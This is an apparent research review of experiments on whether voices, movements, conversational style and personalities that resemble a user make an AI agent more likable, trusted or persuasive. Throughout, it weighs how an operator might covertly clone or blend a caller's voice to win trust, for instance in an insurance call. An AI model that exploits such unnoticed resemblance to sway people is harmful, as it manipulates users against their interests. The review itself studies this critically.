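Even so, a correlation of 0.15 may understate what an operator could achieve. It describes the natural variation among strangers, few of whom sound much like the listener. An operator can choose a voice far outside that range. The curve that Jaggy and colleagues fitted to the likability ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1, is

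likability = 0.47 + 0.11c + 0.17c²

where c is cosine similarity. If an agent's voice moved from c = 0.1 to c = 0.6, like that of the insurance agent in the earlier example, its predicted likability would rise from 0.48 to 0.60. On the matching curve for trustworthiness, it would rise from 0.51 to 0.65. Most people would notice a gain of that size in a product's ratings.

This calculation assumes that similarity causes the preference, which the experiment can't establish. Speakers who sound like a listener may also be closer in age or come from the same region, and listeners may respond to that. A general preference for typical voices is a less likely explanation, because typical voices were no more likable than unusual ones in the experiment that compared them. Such a preference would have made similarity appear to matter even if it didn't, provided that typical voices resembled those of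 most listeners.

A voice's actual similarity to the listener's own predicted how much the listener liked it (0.15) at least as well as it predicted how similar the listener thought it was (0.11), although the two figures come from different groups of listeners. This suggests that people can like a voice more because of a resemblance they barely notice. If so, covert tailoring may be more effective with voices than with faces, where blending in some of the viewer's own face had little or no effect when it was too subtle to notice.

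### Pitches, campaigns and advertisements

University of Cincinnati's *AI can clone your voice. Why that's powerful — and dangerous* describes a Journal of Marketing Research study in which the marketing researcher Kimberly Hyun looked at sales directly. The study combines two sets of observations from real fundraising with four experiments, and uses machine learning to measure timbre in all of them. Nautilus' *The Dangers of AI Voice Clones* (2026) reports that similarity in timbre still mattered after Hyun controlled for gender and pitch.

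The observational part began with more than 7,000 pitches from 14 seasons of *Shark Tank*, a television programme in which entrepreneurs ask a panel of investors for money. The programme showed far fewer pitches, so the figure probably counts each investor's decision separately. Investors were more likely to fund entrepreneurs whose voices resembled their own. The investors were experienced and were deciding about large sums, so the finding is more relevant to persuasion than a rating of a five-second clip.

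But the entrepreneurs spoke in their own voices, and one who sounds like an investor may also have a similar background or have chosen a line of business that the investor knows well. The investor could favour the proposal for those reasons, and would then have favoured it in writing too. Controlling for gender and vocal pitch rules out only two of the possible explanations.

Hyun also analysed over 2,000 campaigns on Kickstarter, a website where the public funds new products. She had no recordings of the people who gave money, so she measured how close each spokesperson's voice was to an average voice. Campaigns did better when the spokesperson's voice was closer to average. This is only indirect evidence about resemblance, because it depends on the assumption that an average voice sounds familiar to more people.

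The Kickstarter result is also hard to reconcile with Jaggy and colleagues' finding that typical voices are no more likable and hardly more trustworthy. An average voice may help raise money without being more likable, or it may accompany something else that backers value, such as a conventional, well-produced video. The two research projects also measured averageness differently and in different languages. Until someone resolves the conflict, the Kickstarter result is weak support for matching an agent's voice to its user.

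In her doctoral dissertation, *A Threat or a Promise?*, an earlier version of this work, Hyun (2023) found a smaller advantage among Kickstarter campaigns that the site's staff had endorsed, which gave backers other evidence of quality. She told Nautilus that similarity matters most when listeners have no other way to judge what they hear. Similarly, facial resemblance helped unfamiliar candidates most. A caller comparing written quotes from three insurers should be harder to sway with a voice than one who has only the agent's word.

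The experiments provide better evidence of cause. In the four published ones, people listening to advertisements trusted speakers more when the voices were closer to their own. The dissertation's laboratory studies also found that people accepted a recommendation more often when the recommender's voice, human or AI-generated, resembled theirs, and greater trust appeared to account for the difference. In the dissertation, measured and perceived similarity had much the same effect.

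### Matching gender and age

An operator can make a much cruder match by choosing a voice of the user's gender or age. An assistant with a few stock voices can do this without the user's voiceprint.

The University of Michigan paper *Sound familiar?* (2025) describes an online study in which more than 300 American drivers watched six short videos of a self-driving car whose voice explained what it was doing. After each video, they rated their trust in the car. The researchers distinguished cognitive trust, the belief that the car is capable and reliable, from affective trust, an emotional bond with it. Drivers reported more of both when the voice matched their gender. A voice of similar age mainly increased affective trust.

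Both cognitive and affective trust rose when a voice matched the driver's gender and traditional stereotypes of that gender, but mainly affective trust rose when the voice matched only the gender. A car's voice doesn't show whether the car will brake in time, so any increase in cognitive trust has no basis in the car's performance. Nobody in the study rode in a car or had to decide whether to take the wheel, and we don't yet know whether drivers would supervise a car less closely because of its voice.

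Gender also complicates research on voices that match the user's more closely. Kuch, Heisler and colleagues had 50 people plan a meeting with an android robot head that spoke in three voices: a clone of the participant's own voice, a voice designed to suit the robot's face, and a deliberately dissimilar voice. Participants liked the robot more with the clone than with the dissimilar voice, but they liked it about equally with the clone and the designed voice.

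The researchers chose strongly gendered voices for the dissimilar condition and gave each participant one of the opposite gender, so that it would clearly differ from their own. The robot's face was ambiguous in gender, so this voice suited neither the participant nor the robot. People may therefore have rated it low because it was badly chosen, rather than because they were drawn to their own voice. The clone had no clear advantage over the designed voice, which is the more informative comparison. The clone may still appeal to designers because it takes five sentences to make, while the designed voice came out of a large project with many human judges.

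Outside the laboratory, gender seems to matter less consistently. Jia, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Voice Assortment Problem*, ran a field experiment on persuasion by voice chatbots. The voice's gender mattered only in combination with its emotional tone, and the effects varied with the customer's gender. Gentle and stern tones both worked better than flirtatious ones. An operator who only matched the voice's gender to the customer's could miss a larger gain from choosing a better tone.

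### When money is at stake

Instead of collecting ratings, Schanke and colleagues measured whether people would risk money on an agent that spoke in their own voice.

The researchers recruited 1,118 people in the United States and Canada for a game with an AI partner. Each player phoned a free number and read a consent statement aloud. For some players, the software immediately used this recording to clone their voice. Before the player decided whether to trust the partner, some partners sent a message, usually a promise to cooperate, while others sent nothing. The message came as text, in a default male computer voice, or in the player's cloned voice.

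About 86% of players trusted a partner with the cloned voice, compared with 83% for a text message, 79% for the default voice and 68% for no message. These figures are estimated from the regression coefficients and the overall rate of trust (75%). The cloned voice did significantly better than the default voice but not significantly better than text, so an operator can't conclude from this that a cloned voice would earn more trust than a text chat. The default voice may have reduced trust, and the clone may only have restored it.

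The default voice was also male, so for many players the clone changed the voice's gender as well as its timbre. A follow-up experiment with 666 people added a third voice, chosen at random from a large collection of speakers. The researchers compared each agent's voice with the player's on four acoustic measures, including pitch and steadiness. Players trusted the agent more when its voice was closer to their own on these measures, which helped explain the clone's advantage.

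The later journal article, *Digital Lyrebirds*, also found that people trusted an agent more when it used their own voice. According to the legal scholar Eyal Zamir's review for Jotwell, this version compared the user's voice with a randomly chosen one, so the result can't be explained by a single unappealing default voice. But a randomly chosen voice will often belong to someone of the opposite sex, so gender may account for part of the effect.

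Zamir also sets out the stakes. Players could keep $1.25 or entrust it to the partner, who could then keep everything or roll a die. If the partner rolled, the player received $3.50 on any number except 1, so the average return was

5/6 × $3.50 ≈ $2.92

Trusting a partner who kept its promise was therefore a good bet, and in the earlier version the partner always kept it. The game shows that a familiar-sounding voice can make people more willing to take a reasonable risk. It doesn't show that the voice would persuade them to buy an overpriced policy, though the players' decision didn't depend on knowing that the partner was honest.

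Telling players that their partner was an AI didn't weaken the effect of the clone. In the earlier version, players who heard their own cloned voice after learning that their partner was automated had the highest rate of trust of any group, 89.5%. But as Zamir points out, the researchers didn't tell players that the voice imitated their own. The caller in the insurance example might accept an automated agent but hang up if she learned that it had copied her voice.

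This is the strongest evidence here that a matched voice can change behaviour, because Jaggy and colleagues, the Michigan team and the robot study collected ratings, and Hyun's evidence on real investments is observational. An independent replication would help, and Greif (2024) has registered another trust game with artificially altered voices, *Do You Trust Your Own Voice?*

The effect may also have grown since Schanke and colleagues ran their experiments. Their clones were made from telephone recordings and sounded rough, and *Digital Lyrebirds* found a larger effect when the audio was clearer. Voice synthesis has since improved greatly. Queen Mary University of London's *AI voices are now indistinguishable from real human voices* describes a study in which cloned voices sounded as realistic as human recordings. However, people can also recognise their own voice more easily when the clone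 is better.

### Is an exact copy too close?

Many people cringe at recordings of their own voice, so an agent that copied its user's voice exactly might be less persuasive than one that only sounded similar, a possibility Hyun raised with Nautilus. None of the AI voices in her experiments matched a participant's exactly, and she suspects that a closer match could become creepy, especially if consumers learned that companies were matching voices on purpose.

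Shimizu and colleagues tested how much of a person's own voice a blended voice must contain for that person to recognise it as theirs. They recorded 21 people and blended each one's voiceprint with that of a stranger of the same gender and similar age, in steps of 1%. Participants rated how much each clip sounded like themselves, from 1 to 7. On average, the rating fell below the midpoint of 4 when the stranger's share reached 35.2%.

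That threshold probably depends on the software as well as on human hearing. Participants rated their original recordings 6.74 on average for likeness, but the unblended clone only 4.36. Most of the likeness was lost in cloning, so blending had to lower the rating by only 0.36 to reach the cutoff of 4. With a more faithful clone, people might still recognise themselves in blends containing much more of the stranger's voice. Older participants tolerated more blending, but this may be chance, since the analysis included only 17 people and the result was borderline (p = 0.048).

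The participants were also listening for their own voice. In the robot study, most people didn't notice that the robot was using a full clone of their voice until the researchers told them one of the voices was a clone, and then most could pick it out. A caller with no reason to suspect a copy may therefore miss one that she would easily identify if asked.

People may recognize a cloned voice without liking it. Rosi, Soopramanien and McGettigan (2025), in *Perception and social evaluation of cloned and recorded voices*, recorded and cloned the voices of pairs of people who knew each other. Forty-seven of them rated clones and recordings of themselves and their friend, and 47 people who knew neither speaker rated the same voices. People who knew the speakers tended to prefer their friend's voice to their own. Almost all of these listeners were also the friend in someone else's ratings, so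 a difference in voice quality between listeners and friends can't explain the preference.

This counts against the idea that people like similar voices because they like themselves, since their own voice should do best if that were the whole explanation. However, Shimizu and colleagues cite a 2013 study in which people found their own voices more attractive. Whether listeners recognise their own voice may explain the conflicting results, because they presumably have to recognise it to be embarrassed by it.

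Rosi and colleagues found that people who knew the speakers rated a clone as more trustworthy, attractive, competent and dominant when it sounded more like the real person. The study found no sign that clones became less appealing as they got closer to the original. People who knew the speakers rated clones no higher than the original recordings on trustworthiness, attractiveness and competence, and sometimes lower. Strangers tended to prefer the clones, perhaps because speech synthesisers smooth out unusual accents and styles. A poor clone may put off people who know the voice because it sounds wrong, while strangers have nothing to compare it with.

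The clones in the trust game were also attempts at full copies, and they increased trust. So there is little evidence yet that an exact copy of a voice does worse than a near match, although moderately similar avatars were more persuasive than identical ones in social virtual reality. But the clones in the trust game were rough, and participants in *VoiceMorph* said afterwards that they were uncomfortable with having their voices manipulated. People may be bothered less by the sound of an exact copy than by discovering that somebody made one.

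None of these experiments measured liking or trust while varying in steps how much of the user's voice was blended into the agent's. Researchers could do this with Shimizu and colleagues' blends in the trust game, setting the user's share at 0%, 35%, 65% and 100%, then asking players whether they had recognised their own voice. If trust rose steadily with the user's share and then fell only among players who recognised their voice, recognition would be the likely cause of the fall.

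### Borrowing a voice the user knows

If people prefer a friend's voice to their own, an operator might be more persuasive by copying the voice of someone the user already trusts. The technology is the same, and the operator similarly hopes that the user's feelings about a person will carry over to a machine.

Kuch, van Lier and colleagues (2026), in *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design*, tested whether a cloned voice carries its owner's reputation over to an animated character. Participants first rated a person they knew, then rated an animated character that spoke once in a clone of that person's voice and once in a clone of a stranger's. If the reputation carried over, the familiar voice should have moved ratings of the character closer to ratings of the person.

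In a small study of 17 students and their lecturer, the voice brought ratings closer for likability and agreeableness but not for competence. A preregistered study of 65 people who followed one of two online content creators didn't replicate either result. The voice brought ratings closer only for extraversion (p = 0.041), and not for likability, competence, trust or the other four personality traits. With eight independent outcomes and no real effects, at least one would reach p < 0.05 about a third of the time.

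A known voice could still affect trust despite these results. The researchers measured whether participants attributed the person's particular qualities to the character, but a listener could trust the character more without seeing it as similar to that person. Participants also heard less than a minute of speech, and many complained about the character's stiff face. In the Purdue experiment, students did trust a virtual version of their professor more, but it had his appearance as well as his voice.

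A familiar voice may also make people listen more critically. Some participants in Kuch and colleagues' 2026 study recognised the voice but said that it differed from the original or didn't fit the character's face. A telephone agent has no face for the voice to clash with, and a frightened listener may not stop to compare the voice with the original. Nautilus describes a Californian mother who wired $5,400 to a man who played her a short recording of what sounded like her daughter in a panic, when her daughter was actually at work.

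## Does copying a user's movements and way of speaking build rapport?

An agent can also become more like its user as they talk, by copying her nods, posture or turns of phrase. People do this to each other all the time without noticing, which psychologists call the chameleon effect. When one of two friends leans forward or folds her arms, the other often does the same a few seconds later. *Virtual Interpersonal Touch and Digital Chameleons* (Bailenson and Yee, 2007) describes an experiment in which people liked a stranger more after the stranger, secretly working for the researchers, had copied them. In another, waiters who repeated customers' orders received larger tips.

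Software can copy a user's movements and way of speaking more consistently than another person can. Early experiments suggested that copying alone made an agent more likable and persuasive. Later experiments have mostly found smaller effects or none, and some of the apparent benefit may come from the agent responding to the user at all, rather than from the copying.

### How an agent copies movement

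The system tracks the user's movement, waits, and replays it. Hale and Hamilton (2016), in *Testing the relationship between mimicry, trust and rapport in virtual reality conversations*, fixed sensors to people's foreheads and upper backs, and an avatar on a screen repeated their movements one or three seconds later. For each direction in which a head can rotate, the rule is

agent's angle at time t = user's angle at time (t − delay)

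If a user facing an agent turns her head to her left, an agent that mirrors her turns its head to its own right, so both heads move towards the same side of the room. An agent that copies her anatomically turns its head to its own left, towards the opposite side. Software can switch between mirroring and anatomical copying by reversing the sign of sideways turns and of tilts towards a shoulder. Nods look the same either way.

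A system can do all this without understanding the conversation, which makes the copying easy to implement but can also make it look odd. Hale and Hamilton had to stop their avatars from copying upward tilts of the head, which looked unnatural in trials.

### The digital chameleon

*Digital Chameleons* (Bailenson and Yee, 2005) reports the best-known experiment. According to *Mimicry the best form of flattery for computers too* (Jarrett, 2005), 69 students in virtual-reality helmets watched a digital agent, shown from the shoulders up, talk for 195 seconds about a campus security policy. For half of the students, the agent repeated their own head movements after four seconds. For the others, it repeated the previous participant's movements, which were equally human but unrelated to the listener.

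*When computers mimic us, we love what we hear* (2005) reports that students rated an agent as more persuasive and more likable when it copied them, even though they knew it was a computer program. The students it copied also kept it in view, while some of the others turned so far that they could no longer see it. The gaze result is useful because it doesn't depend on what students were willing to say about the agent.

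"Persuasive" here means that students agreed with the speech on a questionnaire. *Co-ordination of Head Nods* (Zhang and Healey, 2019), which reused the questions, lists four items on agreement, such as whether the policy was valuable and workable. The students didn't have to act on the advice or risk anything, so the experiment measured liking and belief but not compliance.

Eight students noticed the copying, and the researchers excluded them from the analysis. The agent had copied only about 35 of the 69 students, so nearly a quarter of those it copied noticed. The results therefore cover only people who didn't notice the mimicry, but an operator's users would also include people who do.

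### Who notices, and what happens then

Bailenson, Yee and colleagues (2008), in *Detecting digital chameleons*, studied whether people can detect a computer that copies them. In the first experiment, pairs of people took a very simple Turing test, in which each had to distinguish the other person from a computer by movement in a single dimension. When the computer copied their movements, they identified the human less often than chance, apparently because they took their own movements as a sign of a person.

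In the second experiment, people noticed the mimicry more often when the agent mirrored their head movements than when it copied them anatomically (left for left) or switched the axis, for example by turning its head when they nodded.

People also seem less likely to notice the copying when the delay is longer. In Hale and Hamilton's first study, 11 of 36 people noticed it at a delay of one second, compared with 1 of 26 at three seconds. But in their second study, 8 of 48 noticed it at three seconds, so the true rate at that delay is probably well above 1 in 26.

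People who notice someone copying them may like that person less, according to earlier findings cited by Raffard, Salesse and colleagues (2018) in *Using mimicry of body movements by a virtual agent to increase synchronization*. This fits the information-processing account of similarity, under which resemblance stops counting in an agent's favour once the user knows it was arranged.

### Hale and Hamilton's two studies

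Hale and Hamilton wanted to test mimicry without the other friendly behaviour that usually comes with it. A person who copies someone may also smile more or hold eye contact longer, and can't easily avoid doing so. An avatar can behave the same way whether or not it is copying someone.

In their first study, 50 people took turns describing photographs with two avatars. One avatar mirrored their head and torso movements, and the other replayed recorded movements. On a scale from 0 to 1, people rated their rapport with the mirroring avatar at 0.69 and with the other at 0.63 (p = 0.02). Mimicry had no significant effect on trust, perceived similarity, or how smoothly the interaction seemed to go. The researchers tested several outcomes, and the difference in rapport would not have been significant after correcting for that.

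They then preregistered a second study, in which 40 people each met four avatars. Half the avatars looked European and half East Asian, and two of the four copied the participant after a three-second delay. Average rapport was 0.71 with the mimics and about 0.70 with the others (p = 0.31). Liking and trust didn't differ significantly either, and whether the avatar looked like it came from the participant's own part of the world made no difference.

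The second study also measured behaviour. People walked through a virtual maze where they could approach the avatars for advice. They followed the advice on about 63% of trials whether or not the avatar had copied them.

### What 40 people can show

A null result from 40 people sounds weak, but each of them met two mimics and two other avatars, so differences between people in how generously they rate everyone cancel out. Working from the rounded averages and the reported test statistic (F = 1.06) gives

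difference in rapport = 0.710 − 0.695 = 0.015

standard error ≈ 0.015 / √1.06 ≈ 0.015

95% interval ≈ 0.015 ± 0.03, or about −0.01 to 0.04

The interval excludes the first study's difference of 0.06, so that estimate was probably too high. A small benefit is still possible, because the interval's upper end, 0.04, is about 0.3 standard deviations.

The study didn't settle whether mimicry affects trust. People rated the mimics 0.035 higher on trust on average (p = 0.06), and the interval runs from roughly zero to 0.07, which is half a standard deviation. Any trust people did feel had no visible effect on whose advice they took.

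Hale and Hamilton also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how likely the data are if an effect exists and if it doesn't. The first study's data were about three times as likely if mimicry increased rapport, and the second study's were 3.74 times as likely if it didn't. On those figures alone, the two results roughly cancel out, but the second deserves more weight because the researchers had committed to a single analysis in advance.

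However large the sample, the result would not extend to other kinds of copying, because these avatars copied only head and torso movements and spoke in recordings. A system that also copied smiles, or that could follow what people said to it, might build more rapport.

### Other attempts

Other laboratories have had mixed results with the same technique. Hale and Hamilton describe an experiment by Verberne and colleagues in which mimicry increased liking and trust for one avatar but not for another. Raffard and colleagues tested 19 people with schizophrenia and 19 without, using an agent that copied their movements after a random delay of 0.5 to 4 seconds. Both groups felt more comfortable with the mimicking agent (1.55 against 1.08, on a scale from −3 to 3), but it did not score significantly higher on liking, attractiveness or overall rapport.

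Zhang and Healey (2018) rebuilt the 2005 experiment with full-body motion capture in *Human, Chameleon or Nodding Dog?* and later reported that they had failed to replicate its result. Their 2019 experiment with 54 people again used a speech about student identity cards. Listeners agreed slightly more with a speaker who copied their nods than with one whose real nods they saw (p = 0.031). But they did not agree significantly more with the copying speaker than with one who replayed another listener's nods, which was the comparison in the original experiment. Zhang and Healey consider their evidence for mimicry weak, given how many comparisons they made.

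They also found a flaw in copying nods. In natural conversation, listeners made more quick nods (above about three a second) and fewer slow ones than speakers did. An agent that copies its listener's nods while giving a speech therefore nods like a listener. Zhang, in *Coordination of Nods in Dialogue*, concludes that people's nods in natural dialogue match no more than chance would predict. If so, agents in these experiments were copying a movement that people don't normally copy from each other.

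### The wrong kind of copy

Mimicry can also make an agent less likable. In *The Reverse Chameleon Effect*, Casasanto, Casasanto and colleagues (2020) had 117 Dutch speakers talk for 10 to 15 minutes with a virtual man called VIRTUO, who asked them to explain supermarket items such as ketchup and light bulbs. He either copied their head movements after two seconds, as a mirror image or anatomically, or replayed a previous participant's movements. Participants then rated how likable, friendly, funny, attractive and intelligent he was.

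People rated VIRTUO lower when he copied them anatomically than when he mirrored them (p = 0.005) or didn't copy them at all (p = 0.04). Mirroring did not score significantly higher than no copying in the planned analysis (p = 0.20). Other analyses of the same data gave stronger results, but the researchers chose them after seeing the first result. Nobody reported noticing that VIRTUO was copying them, so annoyance at being copied can't explain the lower ratings for anatomical copying.

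Casasanto and colleagues also suggest why experiments with human mimics tend to show larger benefits. In these experiments, an actor copies some participants and deliberately avoids copying others. If people normally copy each other without thinking, the actor who refrains is suppressing a habit and may seem stiff or cold. The experiment would then show a difference even if extra copying did nothing, because withholding the normal amount did harm. An agent that replays another person's movements has no habit to suppress, so its advantage from mimicry is small.

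### Robots, smiles and slouches

Experiments with physical robots have found a similar split between ratings and behaviour. *In Sync* (2023) tested a simple robot with no human features that could bend in time with a person's movements. The 51 participants gave it higher scores on a trust questionnaire when it moved in synchrony with them, but they were no more willing to risk money on it in a trust game. Synchrony differs from mimicry in that the robot moves with the person instead of a few seconds later. Zhang and Healey also count a 2010 experiment by Riek and colleagues, in which a robot copied people's head gestures, among those that failed to reproduce the 2005 result.

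The most informative recent test, *Listening and Mirroring* (Gomez, Khan and colleagues, 2026), used a virtual counsellor that conversed using a language model and could copy a smile, a lowered brow, a tilted head or a slouch, usually after two to four seconds. Twenty people each had four short conversations with it. In two of them it copied their movements, and in two it used what the researchers call verbal attunement, which meant referring back to what the person had said, acknowledging the feeling behind it and asking a relevant question.

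Responsive wording raised ratings of the counsellor's empathy by about 6.9 points (from 44.4 to 51.3, p = 0.013). Copying movements raised them by 2.8 points, which wasn't significant (p = 0.27), though it may have made the counsellor seem a little more human (p = 0.052). With only 20 people, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. People also mentioned the wording in their comments. One said the counsellor "used specific words I used" and that this made them feel seen.

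Gomez and colleagues also found that women rated the counsellor more highly the longer it had copied them, while men did not. This finding rests on eight women, each counted twice, and a woman who enjoyed the conversation would have smiled more, giving the counsellor more to copy. Bailenson and Yee's 2007 experiment had the opposite result. In it, 90 people shook hands through a motorised joystick before a negotiation. Half unknowingly received a recording of their own handshake in place of their partner's, and in that group men liked their partner more than women did. Handshakes may mean more to men, as the researchers had predicted, but there is little reason yet to expect mimicry in general to work better on either sex.

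### Chatbots that already talk like their users

A chatbot can copy its user's sentence length, tone and choice of words, but not movements such as nodding. Language models do some of this without being instructed to.

Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, measured it in real conversations with ChatGPT in eight languages. For any type of word, such as a negation or a pronoun, the score is

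copying = P(reply contains it, given that the message did) − P(reply contains it)

If 40% of a chatbot's replies contain a negation, but 61% of its replies to messages with a negation do, its score is the difference, 0.21. Blevins found this score for ChatGPT's negations in English.

ChatGPT scored 0.068 for copying its users' function words, the small words such as "the", "of" and "not" that people choose with little thought. Its users scored 0.035 for copying ChatGPT's, and people talking to other people scored between 0.020 and 0.036. So users copied ChatGPT about as much as they would copy a person, and ChatGPT copied them about twice as much. The gap was wider for nouns, at 0.442 for ChatGPT and 0.141 for users. Blevins counted mainly nouns that have synonyms, so that repeating one was a choice. But function words are still better evidence of style, because a chatbot asked about a car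 would probably say "car" anyway.

The conversations come from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old, but Blevins cites a study that found a similar imbalance in the later GPT-4o. An earlier paper by Blevins and two colleagues, *Do language models accommodate their users?* (2025), found that models also picked up the style of a conversation when filling in turns of existing human dialogues. Models may do this because they are trained to predict text that fits what precedes it, or because of later training on what users like. Blevins didn't try to separate these two explanations.

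### Does matching style help?

In *The Adaptation Paradox*, Brandt and Wang (2025) tested whether more deliberate copying would improve rapport. In a preregistered experiment, 162 Americans chatted with a companion chatbot for ten minutes. For half of them, before each reply, software analysed the function words in the user's last five messages and used the result to give the chatbot an instruction, such as to adopt a casual and friendly tone. For the other half, the chatbot had a fixed instruction to be helpful, friendly and moderately formal.

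The adaptive chatbot did no better on any of the seven main outcomes. People were less satisfied with it (p = 0.009) and found it less personal (p = 0.046), though even the satisfaction result would narrowly miss significance after a strict correction for testing seven outcomes. Rapport and trust were also somewhat lower, but not significantly. People even thought that the fixed chatbot adapted to them more (4.14 against 3.74 out of 5). Brandt and Wang suggest that the adaptive chatbot kept changing its tone and so seemed to have no stable character. That is plausible, but they didn't vary stability separately.

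The experiment also has a version of the problem that Casasanto and colleagues identified. On average, the two chatbots matched their users' style about equally well, and the adaptive one only kept the match steadier as the conversation went on. Language models copy their users anyway, so the fixed chatbot, like an ordinary person, was not a true "no mimicry" condition. The result suggests that adding explicit style instructions to a model that already adapts can make it worse, but it provides little evidence about what would happen if a model stopped adapting altogether.

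The chatbot's avatar did affect rapport. Some people described an animal in their own words, and an image generator drew it as the avatar. They reported more rapport than people who picked a ready-made animal (3.96 against 3.53), but not significantly more than people whose chatbot had no avatar.

Matching a speaker's rhythm may be more promising. *Exploring the Effects of Personality in Human-Agent Interactions* (Hackney, Sora-Cardenas and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Nishimura and colleagues in which rapport and engagement increased when an agent adjusted its vocal cadence to the user's in real time. In the insurance call, this would mean slowing down for a caller who speaks slowly, a much smaller change than adopting her dialect or personality. It could also simply make the agent easier to follow.

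### Copying or responding?

In most of these experiments, the agent that copies the user also responds to the user, because it moves when the user moves. The comparison agent's movements in the 2005 experiment were unrelated to the listener, so it may have received lower ratings because it was unresponsive rather than because it didn't copy. Hale and Hamilton acknowledge that their method can't separate these two explanations either.

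The best evidence that the form of the movement matters comes from the virtual agent VIRTUO. People liked it less when it copied their movements anatomically than when it mirrored them, although both kinds of copying were equally prompt and equally closely tied to the user's movements, so timing alone can't be enough. But mirroring may have worked better for a reason other than resemblance. When a user glances to one side, a mirroring agent soon looks to the same side, as an attentive partner would, while an anatomical copy looks away from whatever caught the user's attention. The supermarket items appeared in the middle of the table, which weakens this explanation but doesn't rule it out. Hale and Hamilton also cite an earlier experiment in which the direction of copying affected whether people noticed it but not how they judged the agent.

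Other findings suggest that an agent can build rapport by responding well to people without copying them. In one virtual-reality experiment, people liked and trusted a virtual human more when its nods followed rules based on how people nod in conversation, which doesn't require copying anyone. Good human listeners don't always copy either. *Do We Talk to Robots Like Therapists, and Do They Respond Accordingly?* (2025) describes research in which therapists often slowed down when their patients began to speak faster. A voice agent that matched a panicking caller's pace would speed up instead.

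Responsiveness therefore probably explains most of the benefit, and copying adds little. To test this, researchers could compare a mirroring agent with one that responds at the same moments with different but fitting movements, such as nodding when the user leans forward. If both agents did equally well, and better than one that replayed a stranger's movements, copying would have added nothing to the benefit.

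Poor timing can spoil rapport. Gomez and colleagues' counsellor took about a second and a half to begin a reply, and it sometimes mistook a thoughtful pause for the end of an answer. Several people complained that it cut them off, including in conversations where its wording was meant to be empathetic. An operator with a similar agent would probably gain more from getting it to wait until users finish speaking than from getting it to copy their posture.

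## Do people prefer an AI with their own personality or opinions?

An agent can copy its user's nods or sentence length from moment to moment, but designers can also make it resemble the user in more lasting ways. They can make it outgoing with outgoing users, for example, or have it share their politics. With a chatbot, this takes only a few lines of instructions. People rate a chatbot more highly when it shares their opinions, but there is much less evidence that they want it to share their personality. A chatbot they rate highly also isn't necessarily better at changing their minds.

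### Extroverted voices and a robot dog

The claim that people prefer a machine with their own personality comes largely from Clifford Nass and his colleagues. Nass, Moon and colleagues ran an experiment with 48 people and concluded that a few simple cues, such as dominant or submissive wording, were enough to give a computer a personality (*Can Computer Personalities Be Human Personalities?*, 1995). Nass and Lee then had extroverts and introverts use a bookselling website where a synthetic voice read out book reviews.

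*Can Robots Manifest Personality?* (2006) reused their voice settings and lists them. The extroverted voice averaged 140 Hz in pitch and 216 words a minute, compared with 84 Hz and 184 words a minute for the introverted voice. It was also louder and less monotonous. People preferred the voice that matched their own personality. They also thought better of the reviews and the reviewer, although a reviewer's voice doesn't indicate whether a book is good.

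Nass and Lee also found that listeners preferred a voice whose personality matched its words. An operator who gave an agent a quieter voice for quiet users would therefore have to rewrite its script too.

The 2006 study used the same settings on AIBO, Sony's robot dog, and found the opposite preference. The researchers gave about 200 students two personality tests and picked the 24 extroverts and 24 introverts with the most consistent scores. Each student spent 25 minutes giving commands to an extroverted or an introverted dog. The extroverted dog moved faster and more widely, flashed its lights more often, and walked about and wagged its tail more when unprompted.

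Students rated the dog with the opposite personality to their own as more intelligent. On a ten-point scale, introverts gave the extroverted dog 5.67 and the introverted one 3.85, while extroverts gave the introverted dog 5.35 and the extroverted one 4.20. Students were also more interested in spending time with the dog of the opposite personality. They seemed to enjoy the session with it more too, but that difference was not quite statistically significant.

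Only 12 students met each combination of personalities, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. For intelligence, the published test statistic converts to d ≈ 0.77 in favour of the opposite personality, with a 95% interval from about 0.2 to 1.3. Choosing students with clear-cut personalities probably also made the effect larger than it would be among ordinary users, most of whom are in the middle.

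The findings may conflict because AIBO had a body. According to the study, people had preferred a similar personality in computers without bodies but an opposite one in an animated character. In some later experiments, though, people preferred robots like themselves, so a body can't be the whole explanation. The agent's role may matter more. An introvert may enjoy a pet that takes the lead, while an extrovert may prefer to be the lively one.

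### Preferences that cancel out

An average can also hide differences in what people prefer. In *Do We Really Like Robots that Match our Personality?*, Craenen, Deshmukh and colleagues (2018) had 30 people watch a humanoid robot called Pepper make 45 gestures. These were five basic gestures, such as cheering and pointing, played at every combination of three speeds and three sizes. After each gesture, participants rated the robot's personality on five traits and scored it on qualities such as likeability and intelligence. They also rated their own personality on the same traits.

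For each observer and gesture, the researchers computed a distance between the two personalities:

distance = √[(own trait 1 − robot's trait 1)² + … + (own trait 5 − robot's trait 5)²]

Craenen and colleagues then checked whether each observer gave higher or lower scores to gestures that seemed more like themselves. Fifteen of the 30 observers scored these gestures higher, and nine scored them lower. Two showed a mixture, depending on the quality they were scoring, and four showed no significant pattern. The researchers argue that opposite preferences like these can cancel out in an average, which may be why earlier experiments disagreed.

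The two groups may have liked the same gestures, though, rather than having opposite tastes. If everybody likes calm gestures, an observer who considers herself calm will give her highest scores to gestures that resemble her, and an anxious observer will give his to gestures that don't. The analysis would then count her as drawn to similar robots and him as drawn to dissimilar ones. For neuroticism, the trait that covers anxiety, observers who favoured dissimilar gestures did outnumber those who favoured similar ones, by 11 to 8. Checking whether all the observers liked the same gestures would help to separate these explanations.

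If people's tastes differ, an operator can't improve an agent just by matching its personality to each user's, and would first have to find out which users want a match. If tastes are shared, matching is pointless, and the operator should make the agent calm for everyone.

### Voices cloned from introverts and extroverts

Nass and Lee built their voices from a few acoustic settings, which may have produced caricatures. Two recent studies used clones of real people's voices instead. *Exploring the Interplay Between Voice, Personality, and Gender in Human-Agent Interactions* (Hackney, Guarenti Zangari and colleagues, 2026) cloned the voices of the most and least extroverted man and woman among 11 people who had supplied usable recordings. The 388 listeners could tell the extroverted woman's voice from the introverted woman's, but couldn't reliably tell the men's voices apart.

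Tentative evidence suggested that listeners perceived their own personality in the voices, especially in the first one they heard. If so, users project some of the similarity they perceive in agents, and an operator may get this effect without matching the agent to the user.

In a follow-up with the same four voices, Hackney and colleagues had 146 students listen to a five-minute passage about job burnout. The extroverted woman's voice was significantly more likable than the introverted woman's (p = 0.008), and the men's voices did not differ. Matching the voice to the listener's personality had no significant effect. Among the 78 students who heard an extroverted voice first, the more extroverted students did not like it significantly more, although a sample of that size could easily miss a correlation of 0.2.

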